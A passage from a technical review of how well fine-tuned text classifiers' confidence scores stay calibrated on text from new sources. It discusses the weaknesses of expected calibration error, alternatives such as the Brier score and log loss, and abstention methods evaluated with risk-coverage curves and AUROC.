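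These datasets differ in several ways at once. Fear accounts for 0.2% of the German Facebook posts and 9.6% of the Spanish tweets in one collection. The labelling rules also differ. In GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments, "joy" covers many finer-grained positive emotions, some of which an annotator elsewhere might not call joy. Developers who reuse a classifier will often face this mixture of differences, but it makes it hard to attribute the rise in ECE to any one cause.

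The in-domain errors are relevant to the dispute of 2020 because they are even larger than most of those in Kong and colleagues' experiments, although these models had only four labels to choose from. A long list of labels therefore isn't necessary for bad calibration. Nine of the ten training sets contain fewer than 4,300 texts, and training lasted up to 20 passes. Piccolo and colleagues kept the version of each model with the best macro-F1, which doesn't measure confidence. All this fits the explanation that bad calibration comes from training for a long time on little data. Piccolo and colleagues also checked whether the extra weight they gave to rare emotions in training caused the errors, but removing its effect left calibration unchanged. Some of the error may still be an artefact of the measurement, because they used 15 bins and the smallest test set has only 163 texts, so a few predictions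 can determine a bin's accuracy.

Decision models take a question and a list of possible answers and return a probability for each answer. Three of them, tested on the same texts without any training on the ten datasets, had average ECEs between 8.8 and 9.8 points. A developer with no labelled data from the new source would therefore have got about half the calibration error, or less, by using one of these models instead of an encoder fine-tuned on posts from another source.

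Two other studies from late 2026 cover newer encoders that use the design of ModernBERT, a 2024 successor to BERT. These encoders are themselves decision models, so the options come with the input and can change from one question to the next. A new dataset may therefore bring a new task as well as new text.

In *Joint or Per-Option?*, Stekel (2026) trained six such encoders, with 17 million to 1 billion parameters, and checked which benchmark datasets shared a source with the training data. In one text classification benchmark, 18 of the 22 datasets did. The 150-million-parameter model had an ECE of 16.1 points on the four unseen datasets, compared with about 6.9 on the other 18, a figure implied by the published averages. Three other models were also worse calibrated on the unseen datasets, but two were slightly better, and four datasets are too few for a firm conclusion. A second benchmark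 gives stronger evidence because it has 145 unseen tasks. Stekel scored the probabilities on this benchmark by their squared distance from the correct answer, and none of the six models beat a program that gives every option the same probability. The models picked the right option more often than that program would, so their poor scores come from overconfidence.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, made a much simpler change: they altered the test texts and kept the labels. They tested Laya, a model built on ModernBERT-large, and a version of it that they had fine-tuned further. Typing a support request in capital letters doesn't change what it is about, so this is a clear case of covariate shift. Capitals cut Laya's accuracy from 68% to 50% and raised its calibration error from 17.0 points to 26.0. The further fine-tuned version's error rose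 from 5.6 to 20.2. Each calibration error is an average of the ECE over groups of questions with similar numbers of options. A language model wrote and labelled the test items, and both classifiers already apply a stored temperature correction, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real requests. The results do show that a classifier can be well calibrated on clean text and poorly calibrated on altered text, even when the topic, task and labels stay the same.

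In the same study, the English version of Laya had an ECE of 5.8 points on 322 texts in 12 languages, the lowest of its seven test sets. It was underconfident by 22 points on the Japanese texts and overconfident by 15 on the Arabic ones, though each language had at most a few dozen texts. Errors in opposite directions can cancel within a confidence bin, which lowers the overall ECE.

### Where the results agree

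Calibration nearly always gets worse on text from a new source. Calibration error rises in all twelve rows of Desai and Durrett's main results, for all five of Xiao and colleagues' encoders, and for both of Piccolo and colleagues' encoders. The exceptions are two of Stekel's models on four datasets and BERT on one half of HellaSWAG. Studies that report the direction of the overall error usually find overconfidence.

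Studies agree much less on how large the rise in calibration error will be, and the loss of accuracy is a poor guide to it. From SNLI to MNLI, BERT lost 16.5 points of accuracy and its ECE rose by 4.5. From Quora to Twitter, it lost only 2.6 points of accuracy, but its ECE rose by 5.8. In-domain calibration can also be a poor guide. DA had the lowest error of the four models on SNLI but the second highest on MNLI, and XLNet was better calibrated than BERT in-domain but not on the new source. A developer has to label some text from a new source to find out how far off a classifier's probabilities are there.

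## What expected calibration error hides when accuracy falls

BERT's accuracy fell by 45 points between SWAG and HellaSWAG, but its ECE rose by only 10 points, to 12.6. The rise in ECE would be similar whether BERT's confidence dropped mainly on the questions it got wrong or by about the same amount on every question, though the second would be far less useful.

### How far confidence follows accuracy down

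Without the absolute values in the ECE formula, the weighted gaps would add up to overall accuracy minus overall mean confidence. Taking absolute values first can only make the total larger:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr| \;\ge\; \Bigl|\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)\Bigr| = \bigl|\text{accuracy} - \text{mean confidence}\bigr|$$

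The two sides are equal when every bin errs in the same direction. Afrin and Shihab prove the same inequality for calibration error measured without bins.

As it did for RoBERTa, the inequality limits BERT's mean confidence, which Desai and Durrett don't report. On SWAG, BERT's accuracy was 79.4% and its ECE 2.5 points, so its mean confidence was at least 76.9%. On HellaSWAG, with 34.5% accuracy and an ECE of 12.6 points, it was at most 47.1%. Mean confidence therefore fell by about 30 points or more while accuracy fell by 45. (These figures are averages over five training runs, and the inequality holds for averages too.)

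If BERT was overconfident in every HellaSWAG bin, its mean confidence there was exactly 47.1%, and the out-of-domain ECE splits into three parts:

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{new}} = \text{in-domain overconfidence} + \text{fall in accuracy} - \text{fall in mean confidence}$$

The first part is small for a classifier that is well calibrated in-domain. For BERT, it lies between −2.5 and 2.5 points. The out-of-domain ECE is then mostly the amount by which accuracy fell more than confidence.

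A model's confidence can rise when its accuracy falls. The small Decomposable Attention network had an ECE of 40.4 points on HellaSWAG, where its accuracy was 32.5%. If it was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence there was 72.9%. On SWAG, it was more accurate, but its mean confidence was at most 52.8%.

### Zero error without information

Suppose a developer keeps BERT's answers on HellaSWAG but sets the confidence in each to 34.5%, BERT's accuracy on that dataset, and divides the remaining 65.5% equally among the other three endings. All the predictions now fall in one bin, where mean confidence equals accuracy, so the ECE drops from 12.6 points to zero.

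The new probabilities are useless for deciding which answers to trust, because they are the same for every question. The developer also had to know the accuracy on HellaSWAG to choose that shared probability.

Kong and colleagues note that a classifier that guesses at random can also have no calibration error, so they want calibration to improve without a large loss of accuracy. Reporting accuracy next to ECE exposes the random guesser but not the constant-confidence classifier, which gives the same answers as BERT. To detect the constant-confidence classifier, researchers have to report how widely the confidences vary or use a score that is better when the probabilities are informative.

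### The choice of bins

Errors can also cancel inside a bin. For example, a bin might hold 100 answers with confidences between 70% and 80%. Half have 71% confidence, and 45 of those 50 are right. The other half have 79% confidence, and only 30 are right. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so this bin adds nothing to the ECE. With bins five points wide, the two halves fall into separate bins, each with an error of 19 points.

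Splitting a bin can never lower ECE, for the same reason that ECE can't be smaller than the overall gap. The ten invented predictions used earlier to explain ECE have very different errors under different bins:

| Bins | ECE (points) |
|---|---|
| One bin for everything | 11.5 |
| Ten of equal width | 26.5 |
| Twenty of equal width | 34.9 |
| Five with two predictions each | 27.9 |
| One for each prediction | 37.7 |

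The first row is just the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. The last row is the average distance between each confidence and 0 or 1, which doesn't measure calibration. Bins need to be narrow enough to limit cancellation but contain enough examples to estimate accuracy reliably.

Two studies that both use ten equal-width bins may still differ in resolution. Paraphrase detection has two labels, so it uses only the five bins above 50%, while natural language inference uses seven and HellaSWAG eight. Most in-domain predictions also tend to fall in the top bin, while lower confidences on a new source spread predictions across more bins, so overconfidence and underconfidence may cancel out more in the in-domain figure than in the out-of-domain one.

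A common alternative is to put equal numbers of predictions in each bin. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) compared the two approaches on simulated predictions with the same statistics as real image classifiers' predictions. Equal-count bins consistently gave estimates closer to the true calibration error. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) also lists adaptive and smoothed versions of ECE as ways to reduce the problem.

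### Small samples and low accuracy

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier has a positive ECE on a finite test set, because the share of right answers in a bin varies by chance and every deviation counts as error. In a bin of four answers, the gap between accuracy and confidence averages 19 percentage points at 50% confidence and 13 at 90%. In a bin of 100 answers, the averages are about 4.0 and 2.4 points.

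The excess is larger at 50% because right and wrong answers are then most evenly mixed. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, work this out for the squared gap. If *C* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a bin with *n* predictions overstates its squared gap on average by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(C - \hat{P})}{n}.$$

The variance of *C* alone (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) is 0.25 when 50% of answers are right and 0.09 when 90% are. It shrinks further if confidence is higher on the right answers. So when accuracy falls from 90% towards 50%, measured ECE can rise even if the true calibration error doesn't.

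Sampling bias in ECE can reverse a conclusion about which models are better calibrated. Minderer and colleagues compared image classifiers of one family, all fine-tuned on the same dataset, and found a nearly linear relationship between ECE and error rate. Whether more accurate models looked better or worse calibrated depended on the number of bins. With many bins, the bias is larger and raises the ECE of the less accurate models most.

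Sampling bias can't account for BERT's ECE of 12.6 points on HellaSWAG. For a calibrated classifier tested on the dataset's 5,021 questions with eight usable bins, a rough calculation puts the bias at no more than 1.6 points. The bias is even smaller when the true gaps are large, because chance then lowers a measured gap about as often as it raises it. On SNLI, the same calculation gives a bias of up to 1.5 points, so the difference between the two small networks' ECEs, 1.0 and 1.3, is too small to rank them.

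Calibration estimates from smaller test sets are much less reliable. In Roelofs and colleagues' simulations, detecting a calibration error of 2 points took more than 10,000 predictions, and with fewer than 500, only errors above 10 points could be detected reliably. Several of the 2026 measurements on shifted text used test sets of a few hundred items or fewer.

Roelofs and colleagues recommend two corrections. Debiased ECE estimates how much chance adds to the error in each bin and subtracts it. Their own method uses equal-sized bins and increases their number as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. It was less biased than debiased ECE in most of their simulations, but it assumes that more confident answers are right more often. They justify this assumption on the grounds that the test data resemble the training data, so it can fail on data from a new source, as in the bin above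 where answers with 79% confidence were less accurate than those with 71%. Debiased ECE with equal-sized bins is therefore the safer choice for a study of domain shift.

### Brier score and log loss

The Brier score doesn't need bins. It adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the true outcome, which is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. For the probabilities 78.6%, 17.5% and 3.9%, the score is 0.08 if the first label is correct and 1.57 if the third is.

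A simpler version looks only at the predicted label and averages $(\hat{P} - C)^2$. Write *a*(*p*) for the accuracy of answers given confidence *p*, and *A* for overall accuracy. The average then separates into three terms:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat{P} - a(\hat{P}))^2\bigr]}_{\text{calibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\bigl(a(\hat{P})\bigr)}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{A(1 - A)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

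The calibration term resembles ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between answers with different confidences, and it is subtracted because such differences are useful. If every answer has the same confidence, resolution is zero. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy.

Two invented classifiers, each 35% accurate on questions with four choices, show the difference from ECE:

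| | One level of confidence | Two levels of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 35% confidence on all, 35% right | 90% confidence on a quarter, 80% right; 30% on the rest, 20% right |
| ECE | 0 points | 10 points |
| Calibration term | 0 | 0.0100 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.0675 |
| Uncertainty | 0.2275 | 0.2275 |
| Brier score | 0.2275 | 0.1700 |
| Log loss | 0.647 | 0.531 |

The second classifier is overconfident at every confidence level, but its probabilities are far more useful. Someone who accepts only the answers it gives with 90% confidence will be right four times out of five, even though most of its answers on the task are wrong. ECE ranks it below the uninformative classifier, whereas the Brier score ranks it above.

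Log loss, the cross-entropy that fine-tuning minimises, gives the same ranking. As with the Brier score, the table applies it to whether each answer is right. Both scores are strictly proper, meaning their expected value is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. The two differ most on confident mistakes. A wrong answer at 99.9% has a log loss of 6.9, and the loss grows without limit as confidence approaches 100%, while the predicted-label Brier score never exceeds 1. A few such mistakes can therefore dominate a test set's average log loss. Afrin and Shihab prevent infinite values by keeping every probability at least one millionth away from 0 and 1, which caps the loss on a single answer at 13.8.

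Neither score isolates calibration. The uncertainty term in the Brier score, *A*(1 − *A*), is the score of a calibrated classifier with constant confidence and accuracy *A*. It is 0.164 at BERT's SWAG accuracy and 0.226 at its HellaSWAG accuracy, so that classifier's score would rise by 0.06 with no loss of calibration. A rise on a new source may therefore reflect harder questions, worse confidence estimates or both. Papers can address this by publishing the three terms of the Brier score, or at least by comparing the score with *A*(1 − *A*).

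### Errors in opposite directions

ECE ignores which label a classifier chose, which matters when label frequencies change, as they do between Quora and Twitter. By the earlier calculation, an 80% chance of a paraphrase on Quora becomes 62% on Twitter, and an 80% chance of a non-paraphrase becomes 91%. If about 38% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are "paraphrase", their overconfidence cancels the underconfidence of the "non-paraphrase" predictions, and the bin shows no error.

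Classwise ECE separates them. For each label, it bins all the texts by the probability the classifier gave that label, compares this probability with how often the label is correct, and then averages the errors over the labels. In the Quora example, the gaps are 18 and 11 points. Classwise ECE also checks the probabilities of labels that the classifier didn't choose. But it needs enough texts for every label, which is difficult with 134 categories of scientific articles. It also makes little sense for HellaSWAG, where the third endings of different questions have nothing in common.

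No choice of bins will reveal errors that cancel among answers with the same label and exactly the same confidence. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) studies this as grouping loss. In the earlier example, two equal groups both get 80% confidence but have accuracies of 90% and 70%, so the confidence is wrong by 10 points on every text. For the predicted-label Brier score, the grouping loss is the average squared distance between the true chance of being right and its mean at that confidence, which here is 0.1², or 0.01.

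Perez-Lebel and colleagues split the expected Brier score as follows:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{calibration loss} + \text{grouping loss} + \text{irreducible loss}$$

The irreducible loss comes from labels that the text doesn't fully determine. In the example, the Brier score is 0.16, the irreducible loss is 0.15 and the calibration loss is zero, so the grouping loss is 0.01. Nobody knows the true probability for each real text, so the grouping loss can't be computed directly. Researchers instead estimate a lower limit. They use a decision tree to divide the examples in one confidence bin into regions, based on the vectors in the network's second-to-last layer. They then check on separate examples whether accuracy differs between regions, and correct for chance and for the width of the bins.

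One experiment used BART, a pretrained language model already fine-tuned on MNLI, and trained it further to judge statements such as "This text is about Science & Mathematics" for questions from Yahoo Answers. Training covered five of the ten topics, and the model showed detectable grouping loss only on the other five. The loss remained after recalibration, as one would expect, because recalibration uses only the score and so makes the same correction to equal scores whatever the topic.

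For familiar topics, a lower limit of zero doesn't prove that the loss is zero. Still, the result for new topics suggests that a developer may correct a classifier's probabilities until ECE is close to zero on a sample from the new source, and still leave it overconfident on some kinds of text and underconfident on others.

### Calibrated through shortcuts

A classifier may also be calibrated because it relies on a cue that works only in its training source. If a word predicts the right label 95% of the time there, a classifier that gives 95% confidence whenever it sees the word is perfectly calibrated on that source. Its ECE there doesn't show that the cue might fail elsewhere.

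Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *The Reliability Paradox*, looked for such cues in five fine-tuned models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on eight classification datasets. They estimated which three tokens contributed most to each prediction, and counted the prediction as based on a shortcut if those tokens were among the 5% most strongly associated with the predicted label in the data. On AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, shortcuts accounted for 92% to 97% of predictions, yet all five models had an ECE of only 1 point. One model classified an article about the United States seeking better relations with "oil-rich Venezuela" as business instead of world news. Bihani and Rayz conclude that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts.

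The AG News result supports the more modest claim that low ECE and heavy use of shortcuts can occur together, but it is doubtful that models with lower ECE generally use more shortcuts. On TREC, a set of questions sorted by the type of answer they need, BERT used the most shortcuts and had by far the worst ECE, 39 points. Across the eight datasets, RoBERTa had the lowest average ECE and the second-lowest average share of shortcuts.

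The measurements also have problems. The definition of a shortcut includes the word "awesome" in a positive review, though the word is good evidence that the review is positive. On SST-2, a set of film reviews with two labels, DeBERTa's ECE is 47 points, although its published figures imply an F1 score of about 95%. For both to be right, nearly all the model's correct answers would need confidences just above 50%. That would be very strange for a fine-tuned classifier, so the ECE calculation for two-label tasks may contain an error.

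Bihani and Rayz also report no out-of-domain test, so they don't show that the models that rely on more shortcuts would be worse calibrated on data from a new source.

### When annotators disagree

All these measures assume that each text has one correct label. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan et al., 2022) argues that calibration measured this way is ill-defined for tasks such as natural language inference, where careful readers often disagree on the label.

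ChaosNLI contains 100 extra judgements for each of about 1,500 SNLI pairs on which the original annotators were divided. In one pair, the premise is "An elderly woman crafts a design on a loom" and the hypothesis is that she is sewing. The votes were 35 for entailment, 31 for neutral and 34 for contradiction. An ideal classifier would report exactly these shares, so it would predict entailment with 35% confidence. If the label with the most votes counts as correct, this classifier would be right on every pair. Its accuracy would be 100%, so ECE would count it as underconfident wherever it reported that annotators disagreed.

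On these pairs, the ideal classifier has an ECE of 25 points. A RoBERTa model that Baan and colleagues fine-tuned on SNLI is right on 74% of them and has an ECE of only 14 points. Dividing its logits by a well-chosen number cuts the ECE to 3 points. But this reduces the average distance between the model's probabilities and the annotators' vote shares only from 26 points to 22, where distance is half the sum of the absolute differences.

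ChaosNLI exaggerates the effect because it deliberately selects disputed pairs, but the effect isn't negligible on ordinary data. In SNLI, an individual annotator agrees with the final label 89% of the time. This suggests that the ideal classifier, which would reproduce how much people disagree, would have an ECE of roughly 11 points on SNLI as a whole. BERT's ECE was 2.5 points, which means that its confidence matches its chance of agreeing with the majority and so can't also match how much people disagree.

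The objection is to calibration against majority labels. If the test label were the judgement of one randomly chosen annotator, the ideal classifier would be calibrated, because 35% of such labels for the loom pair would be entailment. Which labels to use depends on what the confidence is for. A company that will check answers against an agreed label needs majority labels, while one that wants to know how many customers would object needs individual judgements. Where individual judgements are available, researchers can compare the classifier's probabilities directly with vote shares. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (2026) introduces a version of ECE for labels that are themselves probabilities.

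If texts from the new domain were more ambiguous than those from the old one, a classifier that correctly lowered its confidence to match the annotators' level of agreement would appear underconfident. This probably doesn't explain the rise in ECE from SNLI to MNLI, because annotators agree about equally often on both datasets.

### Why researchers still use ECE

Guo and colleagues use ECE because a single number is more convenient than a reliability diagram. The number is in percentage points of probability, so an ECE of 12.6 is easy to interpret. A Brier score is harder to interpret because, as Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out, a score of 0.15 could belong to a classifier with the best possible probabilities on a noisy task or to one with poor probabilities on an easy task.

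ECE also shows differences in calibration that the proper scores obscure. When Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers, the Brier score and log loss followed the error rate so closely that they had to remove its effect statistically to see these differences. After that adjustment, the relationships between model families were largely the same under all three measures. Changing the bins altered some rankings by ECE, but it rarely changed which models offered the best combinations of accuracy and calibration. The agreement may be weaker for text classifiers tested on a few thousand sentences, since this study used image classifiers and its test set of original photographs had 40,000 items.

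Fine-tuned classifiers don't normally give every answer the same confidence. The constant-confidence example proves that a classifier can have a low ECE without giving useful probabilities, but it doesn't show that this is usually the case when a low ECE is published. The risk of a misleadingly low ECE is greatest for methods that push all confidences towards the middle, since this alone can lower ECE on a source where accuracy has collapsed.

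### What a shift study should report

The simplest improvement is to report mean confidence beside accuracy for both sources. Mean confidence minus accuracy shows whether the classifier is overconfident or underconfident overall, which ECE does not. The change in this difference from one source to the other shows how much of the drop in accuracy was matched by a drop in confidence. If ECE is larger than the absolute difference, some bins are overconfident and others are underconfident.

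Afrin and Shihab make the Brier score and log loss their main results and treat ECE as secondary, so that a constant predictor can't look good just because its average is right. This order makes sense for any study in which accuracy falls a long way. Studies should report the Brier score alongside that of a constant-confidence classifier with the same accuracy on the new source. Without this baseline, readers can't tell whether the confidences carry any information there.

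ECE is still worth reporting, preferably in its debiased form with equal-sized bins. The study should state the number of bins and test items, and use in-domain and out-of-domain samples of the same size so that sample size doesn't contribute to the difference in ECE. If label frequencies change, it should also report accuracy and mean confidence for each predicted label. If the new source mixes several kinds of text, it should report both for each kind.

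Most of this requires no new experiments. If researchers release the predicted probabilities and correct label for every test item, and any individual annotations, anyone can recalculate the results with other bins or another score. One more column in Desai and Durrett's table, for mean confidence, would give BERT's actual value on HellaSWAG instead of an upper limit of 47.1%.

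## Ranking predictions by confidence and abstaining

A developer who wants people to check a classifier's doubtful answers needs right answers to get higher confidence than wrong ones. Statisticians call this discrimination, and it is separate from calibration. Two invented classifiers, each right on six texts out of ten, show that a model can have either property without the other:

| | Calibrated, cannot rank | Ranks perfectly, overconfident |
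|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the six right answers | 60% | 99% |
| Confidence in the four wrong answers | 60% | 95% |
| Mean confidence | 60% | 97.4% |
| ECE (points) | 0 | 37.4 |
| Answers above 97% confidence | None | All six right ones, no wrong ones |

The first classifier, like the earlier constant-confidence example, doesn't help in choosing which answers to check. The second classifier's confidence scores are much too high, but a threshold of 97% still separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

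Heng and Soh (2025) prove in *Know When to Abstain* that in the ideal case, where confidence equals the true chance of being right for each text, accepting the most confident answers is the best possible rule. An ECE of zero guarantees much less, because it constrains only averages.

### Measures of selective prediction

In selective prediction, a classifier answers when its confidence reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of texts it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold. The area under it is the average risk across coverage levels, so a smaller area is better.

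The area depends on accuracy as well as ranking. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, describe the best case: a classifier with accuracy *A* that ranks perfectly makes no errors until coverage passes *A*, and at any higher coverage *c* its risk is 1 − *A*/*c*. The area under that curve is

$$\int_A^1 \left(1 - \frac{A}{c}\right) dc = 1 - A + A \ln A,$$

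which is 9.4 points at 60% accuracy and 0.5 at 90%. A random ranking would give 40 and 10 points. A larger area on a new source may therefore reflect only lower accuracy.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

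Xin, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *The Art of Abstention*, proposed the reversed pair proportion (RPP). It counts the pairs in which a wrong answer has higher confidence than a right one, and divides by the square of the number of texts. Without ties, this works out as

$$\text{RPP} = A(1-A)(1-\text{AUROC}),$$

so RPP also depends on accuracy. Gu and Hopkins (2023), in *On the Evaluation of Neural Selective Prediction Methods for Natural Language Processing*, give an example with two classifiers, one right on six texts out of ten and the other on nine. Each has seven reversed pairs and an RPP of 7%. But the first could have had up to 24 reversed pairs and the second only nine, so the first ranks better than chance (0.71) and the second much worse (0.22). Gu and Hopkins call this corrected score refinement. Apart from its treatment of ties, it is the same as AUROC.

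The correction changes how some published results look. Xin and colleagues argue that accuracy doesn't directly affect RPP, and conclude that stronger models also estimate confidence better. Their MNLI figures imply these AUROCs:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | RPP (%) | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, an older network without pretraining on whole texts | 65.4 | 6.81 | 0.70 |
| BERT-base | 84.9 | 2.55 | 0.80 |
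| BERT-large | 86.4 | 2.45 | 0.79 |
| BERT-base, on genres absent from training | 84.6 | 2.41 | 0.82 |

BERT ranks its answers by confidence better than the LSTM does, and the mild domain shift in the last row did not harm the ranking. BERT-large's lower RPP, however, comes entirely from its higher accuracy. Similarly, Xiao and colleagues found that ELECTRA had the lowest RPP of their five encoders both in-domain and out-of-domain, but it also made the fewest mistakes, so it may not be the best at ranking.

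### Temperature scaling and the ranking

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number *T*. With two labels, confidence depends only on the gap *d* between the two logits:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

In a binary classifier, a larger gap between the two logits gives higher confidence at every positive temperature *T*, so temperature scaling doesn't change the ranking of texts by confidence, the AUROC or the risk-coverage curve.

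With three or more labels, the order can change. Temperature scaling raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one, so *T* = 2 means taking square roots. Here are two invented texts:

| | Probabilities before | Confidence before | Confidence at *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First text | 60%, 20%, 20% | 60% | 46% |
| Second text | 58%, 41%, 1% | 58% | 51% |

The first text starts with higher confidence than the second but ends with lower confidence, because flattening the probabilities raises both of its weaker labels a lot, whereas the second text has only one serious rival label, which was already close. Temperature scaling is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of texts by confidence only when there are two labels, although Xin and colleagues write that it leaves the ranking unchanged. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives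 a four-label example in which three inputs change places as the temperature varies.

In practice, temperature scaling has little effect on how predictions are ranked. Rabanser and Papernot tested three image classifiers with 100 labels and found that it consistently lowered ECE but barely changed the risk-coverage results. Averaging five separately trained networks came closest to a perfect ranking. A developer can also choose the temperature to improve ranking. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) does this by minimising the area under the risk-coverage curve on held-out data.

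Some calibration methods make the ranking worse. Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin, which creates large groups of ties. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) reports that this lowers AUROC.

### When a threshold moves to a new source

Suppose a developer will accept errors in at most 10% of the answers. The classifier gives only three levels of confidence and is perfectly calibrated in-domain:

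| Confidence | In-domain texts | Right | Out-of-domain texts | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 475 | 400 | 320 |
| 85% | 300 | 255 | 300 | 180 |
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 300 | 75 |

A confidence threshold of 85% appears safe in-domain but fails out-of-domain. In-domain, the classifier answers 800 texts and gets 70 wrong, a risk of 8.75%. Out-of-domain, it answers 700 and gets 200 wrong, a risk of 28.6%. It abstains on 300 texts instead of 200, but that is not nearly enough. The classifier ranks its predictions equally well on both sources, with an AUROC of 0.75. The threshold fails because 85% confidence no longer means 85% accuracy. Raising the threshold to 95% still leaves a risk of 20%, so no threshold meets the target on the new source.

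Real shifts can also worsen the ranking. As Rabanser and Papernot corrupted test photographs more severely, the classifier's ranking fell further short of perfect.

Confidence can also misrank answers when texts come from different sources. In the pooled 2,000 texts, out-of-domain answers at 95% confidence are right 80% of the time, while in-domain answers at 85% confidence are right 85% of the time, so a threshold accepts the less reliable group first. Even the answers at 95% confidence have an error rate of 11.7%, so no threshold meets the target here either. A system given each text's source could answer only the 800 in-domain texts and keep its error rate below 9%.

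### Abstaining on a mixture of sources

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) studied mixtures of questions from the training dataset and from other datasets. They fine-tuned BERT-base on SQuAD, where each question is about a Wikipedia passage and the answer is a stretch of that passage. BERT gives a probability to every possible stretch, so it chooses among many candidates instead of a few fixed labels. At 60% confidence, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time on questions from other datasets.

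Each test combined 4,000 SQuAD questions with 4,000 from one of five other datasets. Kamath and colleagues compared BERT's plain confidence, usually called MaxProb, with a second model that predicts whether BERT's answer is right. The second model is a random forest, a collection of decision trees, and it uses only the length of the passage, the length of the answer and BERT's five highest probabilities. They trained it on a mixture of SQuAD and one of the other datasets, never the one in the test. They also tried test-time dropout, which runs BERT 30 times with different parts of the network switched off at random and averages the probabilities. The results are averages over all 20 pairings of datasets:

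| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy | Area under the risk-coverage curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 48.2% | 21.1% | 20.5 |
| MaxProb, with the other dataset added to BERT's training | 51.8% | 22.8% | 19.6 |
| Second model, trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% | 19.3 |
| Second model, trained on SQuAD and the other dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% | 18.5 |
| Test-time dropout | 57.5% | 29.6% | 18.4 |
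| Second model with dropout, trained on both | 60.0% | 35.0% | 17.3 |
| Perfect ranking of BERT's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% | 9.6 |

Examples from one unfamiliar source therefore help a system decide when to abstain on another. The gain is useful, but at 90% accuracy even the best method answers barely half as many questions as it would with a perfect ranking.

Part of the second model's gain probably comes from recognising the source of each question. Passage length differs greatly between the datasets, and without it the model's coverage at 80% accuracy drops from 56.1% to 51.7%. When the test questions came from only one source, the second model had almost no advantage over MaxProb. The three-level example would suggest this result, because overconfidence that affects all the texts alike doesn't change their ranking.

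Abstaining on everything unfamiliar would discard many correct answers, since BERT answered between 18% and 48% of the questions correctly on the five other datasets. If a developer has labelled examples from the actual new source, adding them to BERT's own training data and using MaxProb works better than training a second model on them, with an area of 16.4 compared with 17.9.

### Do other methods beat plain confidence?

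Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022), in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, compared MaxProb with six alternatives on 17 datasets, again using BERT-base. They tried dropout with 10 and 30 passes, label smoothing and three kinds of second model. Besides in-domain and out-of-domain data, they used adversarial datasets, which target known weaknesses of such models, for example with sentence pairs that share most of their words in a different order. The table gives areas under the risk-coverage curve for three training sets and four of the alternatives:

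| Training data | Test data | MaxProb | Dropout, 30 passes | Label smoothing | Second model, few features | Second model, full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | In-domain | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 7.0 |
| | Out-of-domain | 23.3 | 23.8 | 22.4 | 22.5 | 34.7 |
| | Adversarial | 32.4 | 32.5 | 31.7 | 33.0 | 40.7 |
| MNLI | In-domain | 5.5 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 13.5 |
| | Out-of-domain | 16.5 | 16.2 | 16.9 | 14.2 | 26.1 |
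| | Adversarial | 28.4 | 29.2 | 28.6 | 29.6 | 35.8 |
| QQP | In-domain | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| | Out-of-domain | 31.7 | 23.6 | 27.9 | 31.1 | 38.3 |
| | Adversarial | 60.9 | 62.5 | 61.9 | 61.2 | 60.3 |

Varshney and colleagues conclude that no method beats MaxProb consistently and by a considerable margin, and their results support this. Their claim that every alternative does worse on adversarial data is too strong, because label smoothing did slightly better after training on SNLI, as did most of the alternatives in question answering. They also call the out-of-domain gains negligible, although dropout produced one large gain, of eight points, after training on QQP.

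Some of these differences may come from accuracy rather than ranking, because label smoothing produces a different classifier, whose accuracy can also differ. The second models score the same answers as MaxProb, so comparing them with MaxProb is fair.

The results of Varshney and colleagues differ less from those of Kamath and colleagues than they appear to. Varshney and colleagues trained their second models only on in-domain data and tested each new dataset separately, and Kamath and colleagues also found that a second model had little advantage on unmixed data. A second model seems to be worth adding mainly when familiar and unfamiliar texts are mixed.

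### Tests from 2025 and 2026

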